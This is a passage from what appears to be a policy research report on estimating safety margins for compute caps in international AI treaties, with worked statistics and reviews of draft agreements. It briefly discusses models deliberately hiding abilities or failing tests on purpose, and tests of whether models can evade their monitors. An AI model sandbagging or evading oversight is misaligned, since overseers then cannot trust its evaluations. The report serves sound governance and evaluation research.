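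Models without good research judgment can still speed up people who have it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and called it "very unexpected". Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

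Their surprise is good evidence that specialists could not predict when this threshold would be crossed, but it is less certain how far off they were. METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the share that METR attributes to AI.

Small differences in the pace of progress imply large differences in how much AI contributes. Cotra reasons that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, Anthropic's methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better methods, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would effectively need to work four to nine times as fast.

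An inspector tracking only training compute would have missed this acceleration, since METR is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain it. With a current efficiency figure as well, the inspector should have noticed it. METR measured the acceleration with Anthropic's version of the capability index, so an inspector who could follow that index over time could check the threshold's first condition directly. Checking the second condition, that AI caused the speed-up, would still require evidence from inside the company.

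### Biology

AI models do well on biology tests, but OpenAI's threshold depends on whether novices can do more with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

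The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI because so few people finished in either group. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though even this difference fell just short of significance.

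The models are now more than a year old, so the trial can't rule out that current ones would help novices more. It still shows that an inspector could predict a model's biology scores perfectly and be wrong about whether the model crosses the threshold. This is because a novice also has to ask useful questions, recognise when an answer doesn't fit what is happening in the lab, and carry out the work by hand. A state that wanted a biological weapon would employ trained biologists, and a trial with novices is weak evidence of how much a model would help them.

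### What nobody predicted

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Taken literally, the remark proves little, because OpenAI kept its losses secret before November 2026 and outsiders couldn't tie their predictions to them. Pachocki predicted further transformative capabilities but didn't name a skill.

The successful forecasts are of averages or well-studied tests. METR's doubling time has stayed near four months since late 2024, and Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench Verified performance to within about 6 points nearly a year ahead. Both follow trends over calendar time, so they depend on the field adding compute and improving its methods at about the usual pace. Neither shows what one developer will get from a given amount of effective compute.

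For specific dangerous skills, the record is much closer to what Yudkowsky describes. In early 2026, a forecaster using the AISI trend could have confidently predicted that models would soon manage longer attacks. But the forecaster would have expected models to complete eight-hour tasks more than a year later than they did, and would have had no way to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would fail on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra would succeed. An inspector can use the aggregate trend to decide how soon a rival's models will need close attention, but judging a particular model requires a much wider margin than the trend's own error suggests.

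## How far the safe upper bound lies above the central estimate

An inspector judging a single rival model needs a margin for everything effective compute leaves out. A simple formula gives the size of that margin, which a treaty could use, and shows which kinds of extra knowledge would reduce it most.

### A worked bound

Suppose the inspector wants to forecast a model's score on a threshold skill, such as the share of simulated hospital attacks that it completes:

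logit(score) = a + b·log10(C) + error

C is effective compute. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which turns the S-curve of a typical benchmark into a straight line. The constant a sets the curve's position, and b sets how steeply the skill rises with compute. The error is the difference between this model and a typical one with the same effective compute. To isolate the error, we assume the inspector knows a, b and C exactly, though no real inspector would.

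This example assumes that the slope b is 1.5 and that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6. A tenfold rise in effective compute then takes a typical model from 18% to 50%, and another takes it to 82%. At 5% risk, the safe upper bound is 1.645 standard deviations above the central estimate, or 0.99 on the logit scale. At 1% risk, it is 2.326 standard deviations above, or 1.40.

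| Central estimate | Upper bound at 5% risk | Upper bound at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 10% | 23% | 31% |
| 50% | 73% | 80% |
| 90% | 96% | 97% |

Dividing the distance by the slope converts it into compute. At 5% risk this gives 0.99/1.5 = 0.66 powers of ten, a factor of about 4.5. The rival's model could therefore be as good at the attack as a typical model with 4.5 times its effective compute. At 1% risk the factor is about 8.5. The general formula is

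factor = 10^(z·σ/b)

where σ is the spread of the errors and z is 1.645 or 2.326. Doubling the spread or halving the slope raises the 5% factor from 4.5 to 21. The margin is therefore widest for skills that depend only weakly on compute.

A spread of 0.6 is within the range for ordinary tests. The medians and boundaries in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* imply spreads from about 0.2 on long puzzles to 0.7 on competition mathematics, if scores at 10^24 FLOP follow a bell curve on the logit scale.

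The real distance in compute can be much larger than a factor of 4.5. If the efficiencies that Mertens and colleagues estimated for models from the same developer follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 5% bound is 11 times the median on MMLU-Pro and 29 times the median on MATH Level 5. The factor of 4.5 therefore applies to an inspector who is fairly well informed.

The inspector also has to estimate the spread from past models. With only ten comparable models, the multipliers 1.645 and 2.326 are too small. Student's t-distribution, which allows for a spread estimated from few cases, gives 1.81 and 2.76 instead. The factors then rise to 5.3 and about 13, so lack of data raises the bound most when the accepted risk is small.

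### What the bound does to a compute cap

Suppose a treaty is meant to keep every model below 50% on the attack test, and a typical model reaches 50% at 10^26 effective FLOP. With a cap at 10^26, a model trained up to the limit would have an even chance of being too capable. Lowering the cap by a factor of 4.5, to 2.2 × 10^25, would reduce that chance to 5%, and lowering it to 1.2 × 10^25 would reduce it to 1%. A developer with eight times the reference efficiency would reach the 2.2 × 10^25 limit after 2.7 × 10^24 actual operations.

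This margin limits the risk from one model at a time. If 20 developers each train a model up to the cap and the prediction errors are independent, the chance that at least one model exceeds the threshold is 64%.

A cap on actual operations also becomes less protective as efficiency improves. A cap on effective compute avoids this, but someone must keep measuring efficiency. Developers would also accumulate better methods that they could not fully use, a problem Larsen and colleagues raise for limits on pretraining loss. Others could steal the unused methods, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly.

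The threshold itself may be wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but says important quantitative uncertainties remain. For biology, it lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of making a weapon. If the right threshold is as uncertain as the model's score, and the two errors are independent with a spread of 0.6 each, the combined spread is 0.85 and the 5% factor rises from 4.5 to 8.5.

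### Several skills at once

Safety rules usually cover more than one skill. Suppose a treaty covers ten, all equally close to their thresholds and with independent errors. To have 95% confidence that all ten stay below their thresholds, the treaty needs about 99.5% confidence in each, because 0.995^10 is about 0.95. The cap then has to fall by a factor of about 11, instead of 4.5 for a single skill.

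Correlation between the errors reduces this factor, but only slowly. If the errors for every pair of skills have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 9.5, and at 0.9 it is about 7. It returns to 4.5 only if all the errors are identical. Negative correlations barely increase the factor, because allowing each skill a 0.5% risk keeps the total risk at or below 5% whatever the correlations, and this requires a factor of only 10.7.

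The relevant correlation is between the formula's errors on different skills. Cyber and biology scores may both rise with compute, but the formula already accounts for that. The errors are correlated if a rival's unusually good post-training improves both skills, and much less correlated if the rival has trained its model specifically to attack networks.

A few skills will probably be much closer to their thresholds than the rest. If only three are close and the others are far below, the factor is about 7 even when the errors are independent. A treaty can therefore also cover skills far below their thresholds without lowering the cap much further.

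### A skill that is either present or absent

A bell curve is the wrong shape if runs split into successes and failures, as they did in some of the seed experiments. Suppose 10% of runs produce a model that completes 90% of the attacks, and the rest produce models that complete none. The central estimate, the median, is then zero, but the upper bound at 5% risk is 90% because more than 5% of runs reach that level.

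An inspector who fitted a bell curve to these scores would get an average of 9%, a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, and a 5% bound of 53%. No run scores near 53%, and a model that has the skill scores far above it.

The correct bound can also mislead. If the share of successful runs falls from 6% to 4%, the 5% bound drops from 90% to zero, although the danger has fallen by only a third. The inspector should report both the probability that the skill is present and how strong it would be if present.

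A cap then has to limit that probability. Suppose its logit rises by 1.5 with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Reducing the probability from 10% to 5% requires cutting effective compute by a factor of 3.1, and reducing it from 10% to 1% requires a factor of 40. This calculation assumes that the probability never reaches zero, although it did for the smallest networks in the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A cap below the scale at which a skill first becomes possible would be much safer, but nobody knows what that scale is for a dangerous skill.

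### Which errors shrink with knowledge

The spread of 0.6 combines several sources of error. If they are independent, their squares add up to 0.36. The following split is invented, but it shows how the calculation works:

- The data mixture contributes 0.14.
- Post-training contributes 0.12. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much this can matter.
- The random seed contributes 0.04.
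- New uses of the finished model contribute 0.06. These include better agent software, better prompts and more run-time compute.

| What the inspector knows besides effective compute | Remaining spread | Factor at 5% risk | Factor at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.60 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Effect of post-training | 0.49 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Effect of the data mixture | 0.47 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Both effects | 0.32 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
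| The finished model's score today | 0.24 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Removing one large source of error narrows the spread only modestly, because the others remain. For example, knowing the effect of the data mixture removes 39% of the squared error but cuts the spread by only 22%.

Testing the finished model removes the error due to the seed, but not the error from uses that people have yet to invent. New uses can make a model more dangerous after it passes its tests, without any further training. A bell curve probably understates the error from new uses, since attackers keep whichever methods work best.

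A rival can also exploit chance by training several models and keeping the best. If it trains ten that differ only in their random seeds, the 5% factor rises from 4.5 to about 7. If it also varies the data and post-training enough to make all the errors independent, the factor is about 11, the same as for ten independent skills.

For the skill that appears in 10% of runs, ten attempts give the rival a 65% chance of getting it at least once. Reducing that chance to 5% would require lowering the cap by a factor of about 110, again assuming the slope of 1.5. An inspector who can track chips may notice ten full training runs, but ten rounds of post-training on one pretrained network are much cheaper and harder to notice.

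### Ways to narrow the gap

An inspector can learn more about the rival's model by training a replica at the same effective compute. If the inspector has the rival's data mixture and post-training recipe, the illustrative 5% factor falls from 4.5 to 2.6. The remaining uncertainty comes from new uses and from two random seeds, the rival's and the replica's. Training four replicas averages out most of the variation from the replicas' seeds and lowers the factor to 2.3, but it costs four times as much.

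A replica trained with the inspector's own recipe is much weaker evidence about the rival. If the two recipes are independent draws from the same range, an inspector who relied on that one replica instead of the fitted curve would need a factor of 7.8. The replica could still be useful for a new skill, for which nobody knows a or b. If it succeeded, that would prove the skill is attainable at that level of compute, but a failure would not prove it unattainable. After a success, the inspector's government would also have a potentially dangerous model to protect from theft.

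Tests on precursor skills are cheaper. For the hospital attack, they might cover finding a flaw in an exposed server, stealing a password and moving from one machine to another. Their value depends on how closely prediction errors for these skills correlate with those for the whole attack. The 5% factor falls only from 4.5 to 3.7 if the correlation is 0.5, but to 2.9 if it is 0.7.

Precursor tests can give better evidence of safety than of danger. If every way to shut down the hospital requires moving between machines, a model that reliably fails at this cannot complete the attack alone. But a model that passes every precursor test may still be unable to combine the skills, as GLM-5.2's weaker results on whole networks suggest. To run these tests, the inspector needs access to the model or a closely related one, and must make sure that the tested model isn't failing on purpose.

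Knowing the declared post-training compute would help less than knowing the full post-training recipe, because the compute figure doesn't show what the model was trained to do. If the figure removes half of the squared error from post-training, the 5% factor falls only from 4.5 to 4.0.

The declaration also has to be accurate. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log each workload with its purpose, user, chip type, model and data. They think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if a company has strong reasons to cheat. A 6% error in a model's effective compute would change its predicted logit by only 0.04. But if the 6% applies to all of a company's compute, the company could hide a whole post-training run that uses 3% of the total.

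Testing the rival's actual model narrows the gap most, but a few failed attacks are weak evidence. After 20 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated that a simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt, so 59 attempts would cost $177,000 to $295,000. A government could afford that, even for several skills.

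A rival could also hide an ability from testers. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had deliberately hidden. For a cyber test, this could mean training the model on a few successful attacks before testing it. The auditors would need access to the model's weights or a way to train it on the rival's premises.

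### Kaplan's proposal

Kaplan wants measurements that help prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. According to Faisal, he proposes three to replace a single limit on loss:

- a capability index measured after post-training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research

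Outside auditors embedded in the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders cannot use.

The index would reflect the effect of post-training on general capability. If using it cut the error by a third, as using general ability instead of pretraining compute did in Pimpale and colleagues' comparison, the illustrative spread would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and the 5% factor from 4.5 to 2.7. The error may fall by less for cyberattack.

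The other two measurements directly test for dangers that concern Kaplan, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could shut down a hospital network. Auditors with enough access could add a cyber test, which would be more useful for assessing that threat than a more precise index.

All these measurements come after at least some training, so they can't replace a cap meant to stop a dangerous model from existing at all, though they could still prevent its use or release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is too late even for that, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release. It says such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, wants evaluators to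 have the same access as employees.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier developers committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

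When METR assessed Anthropic, the company had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. This problem would be worse between rival states. A state would have the same concern about helping its rival, so a foreign government might receive the auditors' verdict without most of the evidence behind it. The verdict would then narrow the gap between the safe upper bound and the central estimate only as far as that government trusted the auditors.

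### Compute caps in draft agreements

Several draft agreements already contain compute caps. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained.

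The MIRI draft sets a deliberately low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and it describes the cap as leaving a buffer against better algorithms. It doesn't state an accepted level of risk or a margin for error in predicting a capability. DeepSeek-V3, close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap. Scher and colleagues did not treat DeepSeek-V3 as the point where models become dangerous, so that gap doesn't show how far the cap is from a dangerous amount of training.

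Algorithmic progress could use up the buffer quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would match the capability of a run of about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, which is more compute than DeepSeek-V3 used. They also cite an estimate that the transformer architecture alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. Their draft would also ban much of the research that produces such gains.

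The monitoring rules would partly substitute for a margin. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a country would have to hand over the training code and give supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only permitted techniques, and the agreement's technical body could test saved versions of the model and pause the training. Monitoring would start at a hundredth of the cap, a much wider gap than the illustrative factor of 11 for ten skills. The inspectors would know the data mixture and the post-training recipe, so they could predict a model's skills better than someone who knew only its effective compute.

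The draft also allows exceptions above the cap, including for safety evaluations, which could permit supervised replicas. It counts a large search over training settings as a training run, which makes it harder to train many variants and keep the best. But its list of controlled methods leaves out those that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so the training cap doesn't limit the error from new uses of finished models.

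*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same training caps and calls many of its numbers best guesses that need further study. Its approval rule is weaker because a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban at 10^24 FLOP and mandatory safeguards from 10^21. It calls both thresholds imperfect proxies and would require a review at least once a year. If efficiency triples between reviews, a 4.5-fold margin shrinks to 1.5-fold. For runs between the two thresholds, it suggests safeguards that include predicting dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't say how accurate the predictions must be.

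Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, come closest to asking for such a margin. They would adjust the cap whenever a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Because such tests are imprecise, they call for a "substantial safety margin", but they give no figure. Their margin would cover errors in measuring general capability, but it would also have to cover differences between general capability and particular dangerous skills, which broad tests can miss.
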